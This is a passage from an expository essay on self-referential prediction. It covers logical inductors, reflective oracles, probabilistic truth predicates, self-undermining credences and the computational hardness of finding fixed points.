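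If the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. Its possible loss grows until the deductive process proves the sentence, and from then on the trader gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all, and the deductive process then proves "φ or ψ." In every world that remains plausible, the shares are worth at least $10.

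A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The main theorem is that, for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor.

### Prices that depend on trades that depend on prices

To keep a trader from making money, the market must set today's prices to account for the trader's trades today, but those trades depend on the prices. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

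Start with one trader. Let q be a list of prices for the sentences its strategy mentions, and let D(q) be the list of shares it buys at those prices, with sales counted as negative. Adjust each price by adding the net demand and clipping the result to the interval from 0 to 1:

F_i(q) = max(0, min(1, q_i + D_i(q))).

F adds a number of shares to a price, which makes no economic sense, but it is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, each sentence falls under one of three cases.

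- If the price is strictly between 0 and 1, the net demand must be zero, so the trader buys and sells nothing.
- If the price is 1, the trader may buy, but it pays $1 for something worth at most $1.
- If the price is 0, the trader may sell, but it receives nothing for a share that may cost it $1.

The trader therefore gains nothing in any world, even one that contradicts arithmetic, so the market's prices can be set without knowing which sentences are true. K29 has the same three cases for a single forecast, and Levin's lemma is the same technique for a bettor facing many outcomes.

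For example, φ and "not not φ" should have the same price. Suppose a trader buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other, in amounts equal to the price difference. At prices of 40% and 60%, it buys 0.2 shares of the first and sells 0.2 of the second, so the adjustment changes the prices to 60% and 40%. The next adjustment swaps them back, so the prices never converge, although any two equal prices are a fixed point.

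A fixed point may include irrational prices, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most $1.

The last step extends this to all traders. The algorithm lists every polynomial-time trader and combines them into one trading firm, with trader k joining on day k. The firm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales back any trade that could lose a copy more than its budget in some plausible world. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^−(k+b). If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and so could the firm, because all the other copies together lose at most $2. But the algorithm sets prices so that the firm can never make as much as $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

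This protection can be weak. If the firm's gains stay below $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, a copy with weight w could earn nearly $3/w. For trader number 20 with a budget of $5, that is about $100 million. Most interesting strategies would probably come much later in the list, where the limit is even higher.

### A trader that switches at 50 cents

Let χ be the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents." Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell one share whenever its price is 50 cents or more. The adjustment F would then add 1 to every price below 1/2, which clips to 1, and subtract 1 from every other price, which clips to 0. This is the response function of the contrary rule, and it has no fixed point. The trader would gain at least 50 cents a day at any price. For example, at 49.9 cents χ is true and the trader gains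 50.1 cents, while at 50 cents χ is false and the trader gains 50 cents.

A continuous trader that buys at 49.9 cents and sells at 50 must do nothing at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as limited precision, since a small enough change in the price barely changes the trade. A trader can become more precise from day to day, but it must fix each day's strategy before the market sets that day's price.

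The cutoff can be any price p strictly between 0 and 1 dollars, not only 50 cents. For each day n, Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. In a logical inductor, this price tends to p as n grows. We can see why by considering two traders with soft thresholds.

The first trader buys nothing at p or above, one full share at p − δ or below, and a proportional fraction in between. It buys only when the price is below p, which makes the sentence true, so it gains more than 1 − p on each share. If the price were below p − δ on infinitely many days, its profits would grow without limit. The second trader follows the opposite rule, selling only when the price is above p, which makes the sentence false, so it gains more than p on each share. Since δ can be as small as we like, the price can't be more than a fixed distance above or below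 p on infinitely many days.

The buyer also has to limit its risk, because its shares count as a sure gain only after the deductive process has worked out the market's price for that day, which may take a very long time. The buyer therefore never holds more than one unresolved share in total, which keeps its possible loss below $1.

Neither trader determines whether the price falls above or below p. Let p be 80% and δ one percentage point. If only these two traders are active, the price is exactly 80%, and the sentence is false. If that happened every day, other traders could profit by selling a sentence that costs 80 cents and never comes true. Suppose one of them sells a tenth of a share whatever the price. The first trader buys a tenth of a share at 79.9%, so the price moves there, the sentence becomes true and the seller loses money. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the price ends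 up so close to 80% that it looks to any efficient trader 80% likely to be below the cutoff and 20% likely to be above it. For a cutoff of 50%, Foster and Hart's forecaster deliberately produces much the same record by alternating between 49.99% and 50.01%.

The same theorem applies to Turing's halting argument. Suppose program Dₙ computes the market's price on day n for "Dₙ halts," then halts if the price is below 1/2 and runs forever otherwise. The market cannot correctly predict whether Dₙ halts, but its price tends to 1/2. The market does better with programs that don't refer to it. If an efficient procedure lists programs that all halt, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n tends to 100%, however long the programs run. If they all run forever, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to 0 for every computable f, even when arithmetic cannot prove that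 they never halt.

### Calibration with delayed answers

The calibration theorem applies to a list of sentences that an efficient program can write out, each of which the axioms can prove or refute. It compares the price of the nth sentence on day n with whether the sentence is true. An exact bin, such as prices between 70% and 80%, would be discontinuous at its edges, so the theorem uses a soft one. A sentence has weight 0 if its price is 70% or less. The weight rises linearly to 1 over a short range of prices above 70%, then falls back to 0 in the same way by 80%. If the total weight grows without limit and the weighted share of true sentences converges, the limit of that share is between 70% and 80%.

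The weighted share of true sentences may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list in which the first sentence is about the parity of one very remote digit of π, the next ten are all about the parity of another, the next hundred a third, and so on. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should price every sentence at 50%. But each group is all true or all false and at least nine times as long as everything before it, so more than 90% of the sentences so far are true at the end of a true group, and fewer than 10% at the end of a false one. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the weighted share keeps returning to the bin, or arbitrarily close to it.

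K29 has a stronger guarantee than a logical inductor because it learns each day's weather before it forecasts the next day's. A logical inductor may have to price a thousand sentences before it learns whether the first was true. Its average error still tends to zero if, roughly, an efficient program can determine whether each relevant sentence is true before the market has to price the next one.

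### Beliefs about present and future beliefs

The introspection theorem concerns reports such as "the price of φ today is between 70% and 80%." The market prices such a report close to 100% if φ's price is inside the interval by more than a margin δ, and close to 0% if it is outside by more than δ. The theorem guarantees nothing about the report's price when φ's price is within δ of either end of the interval. Both δ and the report's distance from 100% or 0% can shrink to zero as the days pass.

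On any given day, however, the margin has to be positive, because χ is a report of this kind. If the price of χ were 49.9%, χ would be true, and a market with exact introspection would have to price it close to 100%.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the gap between today's price and today's expectation of a later price tends to zero. If a sentence's expected price next month is 60%, its price today should already be 60%, not 40%. A stronger theorem, which they call self-trust, concerns conditional beliefs. Roughly, today's probability for φ, conditional on its later price being above 95%, is at least 95%, even if today's price for φ is low.

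This would be false with an exact cutoff. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day 1,000 will be below 50%." If the price is 50% or more, the sentence is false, so its probability conditional on such a price should be 0. The theorem therefore uses a soft cutoff, whose weight starts at 0 and increases gradually as the later price rises above the threshold. For sentences like this one, the later price is so close to 50% that the cutoff gives it almost no weight, and the theorem requires almost nothing. The market can therefore trust its later prices in ordinary cases and still expect them to be wrong about sentences like this one.

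### Is continuity a general way past the paradoxes?

Garrabrant and colleagues attribute these results to continuity and suspect that it is a general-purpose way for reasoners with limited computing time to avoid the classic paradoxes. They add that something like continuity is strictly necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself, and the example of the trader that switches at 50 cents supports this claim. But two of the variations they suggest resemble the other ways around the contrary rule. In one, a strategy may permit a range of trades at a given price, which is the situation Kakutani's theorem covers. In the other, traders see only truth values drawn at random with the prices as probabilities, never the prices themselves. The paper develops neither variation, so it is unclear how much of the theory would still hold.

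One objection is that the market's uncertainty about its own price is artificial. Each day's prices are a finite list of fractions, so anyone who runs the program for day n can read the price of χ and work out whether χ is true. The limited precision is a property of the traders that the criterion allows. Under the sharp calibration score, the market does as badly on χ as any deterministic forecaster does against the contrary rule, because every price is off by at least 1/2.

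Suppose a second market has enough computing power to calculate the first market's price before setting its own. It prices χ, which is still about the first market, near 100% on days when χ is true and near 0% on days when it is false, while the first market stays near 50%. The average of the two prices is then about 75% on the true days and 25% on the false ones. If a third market used these averages as its prices, a trader could profit by buying χ whenever it is priced near 75%, because it is true on those days, and selling it whenever it is priced near 25%, because it is then false. So the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor, as *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out.

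This is a minor weakness in the theorem, because no reasoner can use the final value of a belief while still forming it. But it does make the theorem less useful when someone else can read the belief exactly, as with a leaked forecast.

The guarantees also hold only in the limit. Under a continuous test of yes-or-no events, a forecaster can keep the total error to order √T, but for a logical inductor no program can compute how long the price of a provable sentence will take to get close to 1. Suppose f(φ, ε) were a computable number of days after which every provable φ had a price above 1 − ε. One could then search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for an ε and a day after f(φ, ε) on which the price was 1 − ε or lower. The first search would succeed if φ is provable, and the second would succeed if it isn't, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence tends to a limit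 below 1. Together the searches would decide whether φ is provable, which no program can do for every φ. The criterion also puts no constraint on the first million days, since changing the prices on finitely many days never makes a market exploitable.

Mercier and colleagues make this complaint about all probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit, including the limiting prices of a logical inductor. Statisticians rely on limits too, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. Without such a rate, Mercier and colleagues write, "a miss here is as good as a mile." They are also unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logical relationships. A logical inductor's daily prices are a candidate, though the problem of timing remains.

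A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, and that the algorithm is best seen as an existence proof. That seems right. The algorithm refutes the idea that a reasoner with beliefs about its own beliefs must fall into contradiction or lose money without limit, but it doesn't establish whether a reasoner someone could build would do as well.

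The algorithm is too slow to be practical. It finds prices by brute-force search, simulates an ever-growing list of traders, and cannot prioritize the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's theory of induction, an uncomputable ideal whose basic method of weighting many predictors by their track record is now common in machine learning. They propose trying a small set of fast traders in a narrow domain, with approximate prices, but leave open whether that would work.

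Agents that reason about one another face the same kind of self-reference, because each appears in the others' predictions. Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the study of bounded reasoners from beliefs to decisions. Their agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that yield the high rewards they predict. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses logical induction for programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Some of these programs act only on whether they can prove a statement within a fixed budget, and logical induction assigns probabilities to the statements they have neither proved nor refuted. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a different fixed point, in which a predictor consults an oracle whose answers must match what the predictor then computes.

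## Reflective oracles and probabilistic truth

A logical inductor can handle questions about its own prices because its traders' bets must vary continuously with those prices. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead allows questions with a sharp threshold and randomizes some of the answers. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The machines are programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle, so they can query it about each other and themselves.

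The oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules for every fraction p between 0 and 1 and every machine M that is sure to halt with output 0 or 1.

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Each answer is an independent draw, even when a machine repeats a question.

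### A machine that does the opposite

Let L be a machine that queries the oracle on whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. L outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then x = 1 and L never outputs 1, a contradiction.
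- If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then x = 0 and L always outputs 1, again a contradiction.

So x = 1/2, and every reflective oracle must answer yes to this question with probability 1/2. If the cutoff is 80%, the same argument shows that L outputs 1 with probability 80% and the oracle answers yes with probability 20%.

L receives the oracle's answer before it acts and always does the opposite. A randomized forecaster cannot guarantee sharp calibration if its draw is revealed in this way. The oracle avoids this problem because its answer concerns the probability of L's output over all possible draws, not the output of the current run.

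Another machine can estimate L's probability by binary search, asking the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. If the first answer is yes, the search moves to the upper half, where every later answer is no, and the estimate approaches 1/2 from above. If the first answer is no, it approaches 1/2 from below. In both cases, no finite number of answers can establish that the probability is exactly 1/2. This is how the oracle avoids the diagonal argument, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

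### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single oracle can answer every question about every machine. A consistent answer for L alone does not prove this.

A candidate consists of two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list contains the values query(M, p), the chance that the oracle answers yes about M and p. The other contains the values eval(M), the supposed probability that M outputs 1. The set of all candidates is convex. It is also compact if we count a sequence of candidates as convergent whenever each entry converges.

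The set-valued map takes a candidate (query, eval) to all candidates (query′, eval′) that satisfy two sets of conditions. The first covers the oracle's answers:

- query′(M, p) = 1 if eval(M) > p.
- query′(M, p) = 0 if eval(M) < p.
- query′(M, p) can be anything from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p.

The second updates each machine's evaluation by following it for one step and treating the result as a new machine:

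- If M halts with output 1 or 0, eval′(M) is 1 or 0.
- If M makes an ordinary calculation and becomes N, eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M tosses a coin, eval′(M) is the average of the evaluations of the two machines it may become, weighted by their chances.
- If M consults the oracle, eval′(M) is the same kind of average, with the weights taken from the entry in query for that question.

At a fixed point, the answers agree with the evaluations, which agree with what the machines do. By induction on the number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M is sure to output 0 or 1, the bounds meet as T grows, so eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1.

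Kakutani's theorem requires the set of permitted responses to be nonempty and convex. It is, because the conditions either fix an entry or leave it free between 0 and 1. The graph must also be closed, so suppose that a sequence of candidates converges and that permitted responses to them converge too. The conditions on eval′ still hold in the limit because they involve only sums and products. If eval(M) > p in the limit, then eval(M) > p from some point in the sequence on, so the answers from there are all yes and their limit is yes. The case eval(M) < p works the same way. If eval(M) = p in the limit, the rule permits any answer, so it permits whatever limit the answers have.

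The proof needs this freedom at equality. If the rule required a no there, the required answer would be yes for evaluations of L of 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, but no at their limit, 1/2. The graph would no longer be closed, and L would have no consistent answer. Allowing only a definite yes or a definite no would not be enough, because convexity requires every probability in between, as with the contrary rule.

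The proof also covers machines that may run forever. For these machines, the two bounds may differ, and the oracle behaves as if the machine output 1 with some probability between them. The oracle's answers therefore do not show whether a machine halts, so it does not solve the halting problem.

### Agents that predict each other

In matching pennies, each player wants to predict the other and respond. If both are programs and each simulates the other, neither simulation finishes. Two deterministic players also cannot both predict correctly, because the one about to lose would switch. A halting oracle would not help either, since it cannot in general predict machines that use the same oracle.

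Fallenstein and colleagues give each player a reflective oracle. Suppose an agent can choose action 0 or action 1, and that u₀ and u₁ are the utilities of the outcomes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a machine that simulates both outcomes and then outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

To choose between actions 0 and 1, an agent can use a program E that simulates both actions and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the resulting utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over possible outcomes, this probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes. For example, if action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers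 no, and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new action with the best so far.

The environment that E simulates may contain other agents of the same kind. In matching pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and let a win be worth 1. The first player, who wants the coins to match, wins with probability s₂ by choosing heads and 1 − s₂ by choosing tails. The first player's E therefore outputs 1 with probability s₂, and the second player's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁.

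The oracle's answers are consistent only at the game's one Nash equilibrium, where s₁ and s₂ are both 1/2. If s₂ were above 1/2, for example, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and s₂ would be 0. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions exactly at the cutoff, not from either player deliberately tossing a coin.

The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their questions. Every equilibrium of the game also corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers must each choose a side of the road, both keep left under one reflective oracle and both keep right under another. Which equilibrium they play depends on the oracle, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favor either. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For a finite set of n questions that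 refer only to each other, with at most B oracle calls per machine, they construct a game of n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give the oracle's answers.

### Learning who the other players are

These agents already know each other's programs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which players have only prior beliefs about each other's strategies. They proved that Bayesian players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth," meaning roughly that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

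Large classes of strategies for which this holds are hard to find. The class must include the best replies of players who consider every strategy in it possible, and those replies tend to be more complicated than the strategies they answer. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed date, or until somebody defects, and defects from then on. One of these strategies is always a best reply, whatever a player believes about which of them the opponent uses.

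Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can carry out, which includes every computable strategy. A program can list the whole class because, when a machine sometimes fails to halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to some action, which makes the machine a proper strategy. The class contains a strategy that serves as a prior over all the others, and a best reply to that prior. Players with such priors therefore satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In a known repeated game, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium.

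A second theorem covers players who know neither the game nor how many others are in it. These players use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, then draws again. For any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1. These strategies can also be limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to them, though it cannot compute how close the current guess is. The 2015 existence proof gave no such procedure. A 2016 version of the work already covered unknown games, but it did not prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting.

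John Nachbar had shown that no class of strategies can satisfy a list of natural conditions together. One of them, purity, requires that for every randomized strategy the class contain a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomized one gives more than some minimum probability. A version of the contrary rule shows that the oracle's class violates purity. On day t, this strategy queries the oracle for what the t-th machine would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere in the list of machines, and on the day matching its position, it does the opposite of what the contrary strategy does.

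Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result in 2001, for games with a small random real number added to each payoff. Rational players in matching pennies randomize only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, and the noise makes the probability of a tie zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not cover payoffs with arbitrary real noise. They argue that within the class, the oracle has enough freedom in how it completes machines that never halt to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the equilibrium depend on a very fragile tie.

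A bigger difficulty is that all players must share one oracle. If one driver's oracle selects left and the other's selects right, they collide even though each has consistent beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for a single agent predicting its own behavior.

### A probability predicate in place of truth

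The same fixed-point argument applies to sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a liar sentence. The usual responses are to discuss truth only in a richer language, or to leave some sentences neither true nor false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed using probabilities instead. They objected that leaving sentences undefined removes the truth values of too many interesting ones, not only paradoxes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

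The probabilistic approach to truth adds a symbol P for probability to the language. The goal is to find a function P that the symbol can describe. The function must be coherent, which means that, for some probability distribution over models, P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. (A model makes every sentence true or false in a way that agrees with the axioms.) A coherent P therefore gives logical truths probability 1 and contradictions 0.

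Even a modest form of exact self-knowledge is impossible. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that if P(φ) = 1, then P("P(φ) = 1") = 1. Let λ be a sentence that is true exactly when P(λ) is not 1.

1. Suppose P(λ) = 1. By the principle, "P(λ) = 1" also has probability 1. But that sentence implies that λ is false, so the negation of λ has probability 1 as well, which is impossible.
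2. So P(λ) is not 1, and λ is true.
3. This proves λ. The theory gives probability 1 to everything it proves, so P(λ) = 1, a contradiction.

The third step works only if the principle is itself an axiom of the theory. But if P must also assign probability 1 to "P(λ) < 1" whenever that is true, then P(λ) < 1 directly implies P(λ) = 1, and no P can satisfy both requirements.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore require accuracy only for open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. Their reflection principle is that for all sentences φ and rational numbers a and b,

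if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Let G be a liar sentence that is true exactly when P(G) < 0.8. If P(G) were above 0.8, the principle would give "P(G) > 0.8" probability 1, so G would have probability 0. If P(G) were below 0.8, G would have probability 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) = 0.8. The principle gives probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies in any given open interval around 0.8, such as "0.799 < P(G) < 0.801," but leaves "P(G) < 0.8" uncertain. That statement is equivalent to G, so it also has probability 0.8, much as in a logical inductor.

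*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* outlines the proof that such a P exists. The space of all coherent functions that give the axioms probability 1 is convex and compact. The proof maps each P to the set of functions P′ in this space that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b." This set is never empty, because we can take a model of the original axioms and interpret the new symbol as P itself. It is also convex, because a mixture of two such functions is another.

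The graph is closed because the reflection principle uses open intervals. If a sequence of functions tends to P, and a < P(φ) < b, then from some point on each function also gives φ a probability between a and b. From that point on, their permitted responses all give the interval statement probability 1, and so does any limit of those responses. The argument would fail for an exact statement such as "P(φ) = 0.8", which may be true of P but false of every function in the sequence. By Kakutani's theorem, some P is a permitted response to itself and so satisfies the reflection principle.

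### What the slack costs

Even under the reflection principle, a false statement about the probability function can still have probability 1. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "P(λ) < 1." If λ had probability less than 1, the reflection principle would give "P(λ) < 1" probability 1, and so λ would have probability 1 too, a contradiction. λ must therefore have probability 1, which means "P(λ) < 1" also has probability 1, although it is false.

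For every ordinary whole number n, "P(λ) > 1 − 1/n" has probability 1 too. In almost every model, the value of the symbol P at λ is therefore below 1 by a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. A model that contains such an amount must also contain infinitely large "whole numbers." *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent, reflective P gives all its weight to non-standard models like these, and so gives probability zero to the ordinary whole numbers, which the language was presumably meant to describe.

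Self-trust is also limited. The reflection principle describes P from outside, and P can satisfy it while assigning probability 1 to its own coherence. But *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P must assign probability zero to the combination of coherence and an "inner" reflection principle, one stated in P's own language. An agent whose beliefs were given by P could reason about its probabilities one interval at a time, but it could not rely on the general principle that makes them trustworthy.

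### A credence that undermines itself

Philosophers have reached the same problem by asking what a rational person should believe. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her exactly if her credence (her degree of belief) that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and she cannot fake a lack of confidence. This is the contrary rule with a credence in place of a forecast. If Alice knows the rule and her own credence, she can always work out that her credence is wrong.

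Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in Alice's position should not believe the rule. Campbell-Moore answers that this response fails for a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when one's credence in it is below 1/2. The equivalence is a theorem, which Alice cannot reasonably doubt.

Michael Caie concluded in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that rationality may require credences that violate the laws of probability. He started from a standard argument for those laws, on which credences are irrational if some alternative is more accurate however the world turns out. Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 that she will be promoted and credence 1 that she won't, which add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would be more accurate either way, with a total squared error of 1.125 instead of 1.25 if she is promoted and 0.125 instead of 0.25 if she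 isn't.

Caie objects that Alice's credences affect whether she gets the promotion. If she has credence 0.5 that she will get it and 1 that she won't, she won't get it, and her total error is 0.25. If her credences are 0.25 and 0.75, she will get it, and her total error is 1.125. Caie proposes scoring each pair of credences only by its error in the world that would result from holding it. By that standard, 0.5 and 1 are the best credences Alice can have. The best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has an error of 0.5.

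Campbell-Moore replied in 2015. Her abstract lists several objections to Caie's criterion, including that it depends on the scoring rule and that it makes people wrong about their own credences. A sentence from her thesis illustrates the first objection. It is true exactly if one's credence in it is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.55 while one's credence in its negation is at least 0.2. Under squared error, the best credences in the sentence and its negation are 0.55 and 0.2, with an error of 0.2425, compared with 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes each credence by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, the second pair is better, with a penalty of about 0.69 compared with 0.82. Both are standard proper scoring rules, and both normally support the requirement that credences be coherent.

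According to the thesis, Caie's criterion can also favor negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences. I think these results are a good reason to reject the criterion, though they don't determine what Alice should believe.

Betting arguments do not help her either. At Caie's recommended credences, Alice would pay $1.50 for a pair of bets that together return exactly $1. But coherence would not protect her, because whatever her credence in promotion, she will lose at least 50 cents on a $1 bet, just as a market would to the trader that switches at 50 cents. Campbell-Moore concludes that in such cases people should not bet according to their credences.

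Campbell-Moore proposes that Alice judge the accuracy of alternative credences from the standpoint of her current ones, so that she gets no credit for changing the facts. Alice then can't settle on any single number, because whichever she adopts, another looks more accurate. Campbell-Moore therefore allows imprecise credences, represented by a set of numbers. For example, a credence of 0 would make 1 correct, and a credence of 1 would make 0 correct, so replacing each member of the set {0, 1} with the credence it makes correct gives the same set. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues instead that a rational person should suspend judgment.

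Open intervals let Alice be consistent, but her credence can still be wrong. If her credence is 1/2 and she knows this only to within ever smaller margins, she can consistently assign probability 1/2 to her credence being just below the cutoff. But her boss applies the cutoff to her actual credence, so she does not get the promotion, and her credence is off by 1/2. It would be correct only if the boss tossed a fair coin when her credence was exactly 1/2, as a reflective oracle does for the liar machine.

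## How hard the fixed point is to find

Fixed-point theorems guarantee that a suitable forecast exists, but they don't give a quick way to find it. For a single yes-or-no event, K29 can find its forecast quickly by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 and keeping the half in which its error function S changes sign. Ten halvings locate the zero of S to within a thousandth, and twenty to within a millionth. Perdomo and Recht note that an approximate zero is good enough if the permitted error shrinks as the record grows.

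The same method can find a fixed point of the world's response, but each step then requires publishing a forecast. For the schools with varied cutoffs, republishing the last observed dropout rate led to swings between 0.3 and 0.6. With this method, the agency first forecasts 0.5, which is too high because it produces a rate of 0.45. The next forecasts, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.469, are too low, and 0.484 is too high. After these six forecasts, the agency knows that a fixed point lies between 0.469 and 0.484.

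### Following a line through the triangles

Halving works because a forecast that is a single number can only be too high or too low. With three possible outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle. The error at that point has a direction, but knowing the direction doesn't rule out half the triangle, because the path from the point to the fixed point may bend.

The proof of Sperner's lemma contains a search method, which Goldberg (2011) explains with a picture in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*. The method divides the triangle into small ones and labels their corners 0, 1 or 2, as in the proof of Levin's lemma. It treats every edge with the labels 0 and 1 as a door, and arranges the boundary so that only one door leads in from outside. The search enters through that door. If the third corner of the small triangle has label 2, the search is over. Otherwise the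 triangle has exactly one other door, and the search goes through it. The path never returns to a triangle it has visited, so it must end, and it can end only in a triangle with all three labels.

The path may be very long, however, because the number of cells grows exponentially with more outcomes or a finer grid, and the path may visit a large share of them. Computer scientists study this difficulty through a problem called End of the Line. Its points are all the strings of n bits, so there are about 10³⁰ of them when n = 100. Two short programs compute the next and previous points on a line. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another endpoint. The class PPAD contains every search problem that a fast program can translate into End of the Line. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in PPAD and a fast program can also translate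 End of the Line into it.

Finding a fixed point probably can't be shown to be NP-complete, which is the usual evidence that a problem is hard. Goldberg gives an argument by Nimrod Megiddo. Suppose a fast program could turn any logical formula into a game whose equilibria show whether the formula can be satisfied. Every game has an equilibrium, so if a formula were unsatisfiable, an equilibrium of its game would be a short proof of that. Few theorists believe that such proofs always exist. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence than NP-completeness, partly because researchers had found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems by 2011, but thousands of NP-complete ones.

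### Turning a forecaster into an equilibrium finder

The multi-outcome procedures described earlier look slow because they solve a fixed-point problem every day. Hazan and Kakade showed that avoiding fixed points cannot yield a fast general method unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

Their version of weak calibration divides the space of forecasts over d outcomes into small cells of diameter less than ε. Each forecast's weight is split among the corners of its cell, with more going to nearer corners. Each corner then has a sum of the weighted differences between forecasts and outcomes. The calibration error is the total size of these sums over all corners, divided by the number of days.

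Suppose that, for some constant c > 0, an algorithm achieves an error of ε^c at every precision ε, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Then randomized algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. The time limit covers all days together, so a forecaster that works quickly each day but needs an enormously long record does not meet it.

The proof uses the forecaster as part of a program that finds equilibria in two-player games, where each player has d actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An outcome is now a pair of actions, so there are d² outcomes. The program repeats four steps.

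1. The forecaster gives a probability distribution over pairs of actions.
2. Each player adds random noise of up to δ to every probability in the forecast of the opponent's action, then picks the best reply to the result.
3. The program reports the two chosen actions to the forecaster as the day's outcome.
4. The forecaster updates its record.

At the end, the program picks a random day and moves that day's forecast to a corner of its cell, choosing each corner with probability equal to its weight. It outputs the players' average replies to that corner.

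The noise makes the average reply continuous. In matching pennies, the exact best reply of the player who wants the coins to match jumps from tails to heads when the forecast chance that the other player shows heads passes 50%. With noise of up to 10 percentage points, his chance of showing heads rises gradually from zero at a forecast of 40% to 100% at a forecast of 60%. At 45%, he shows heads one time in eight.

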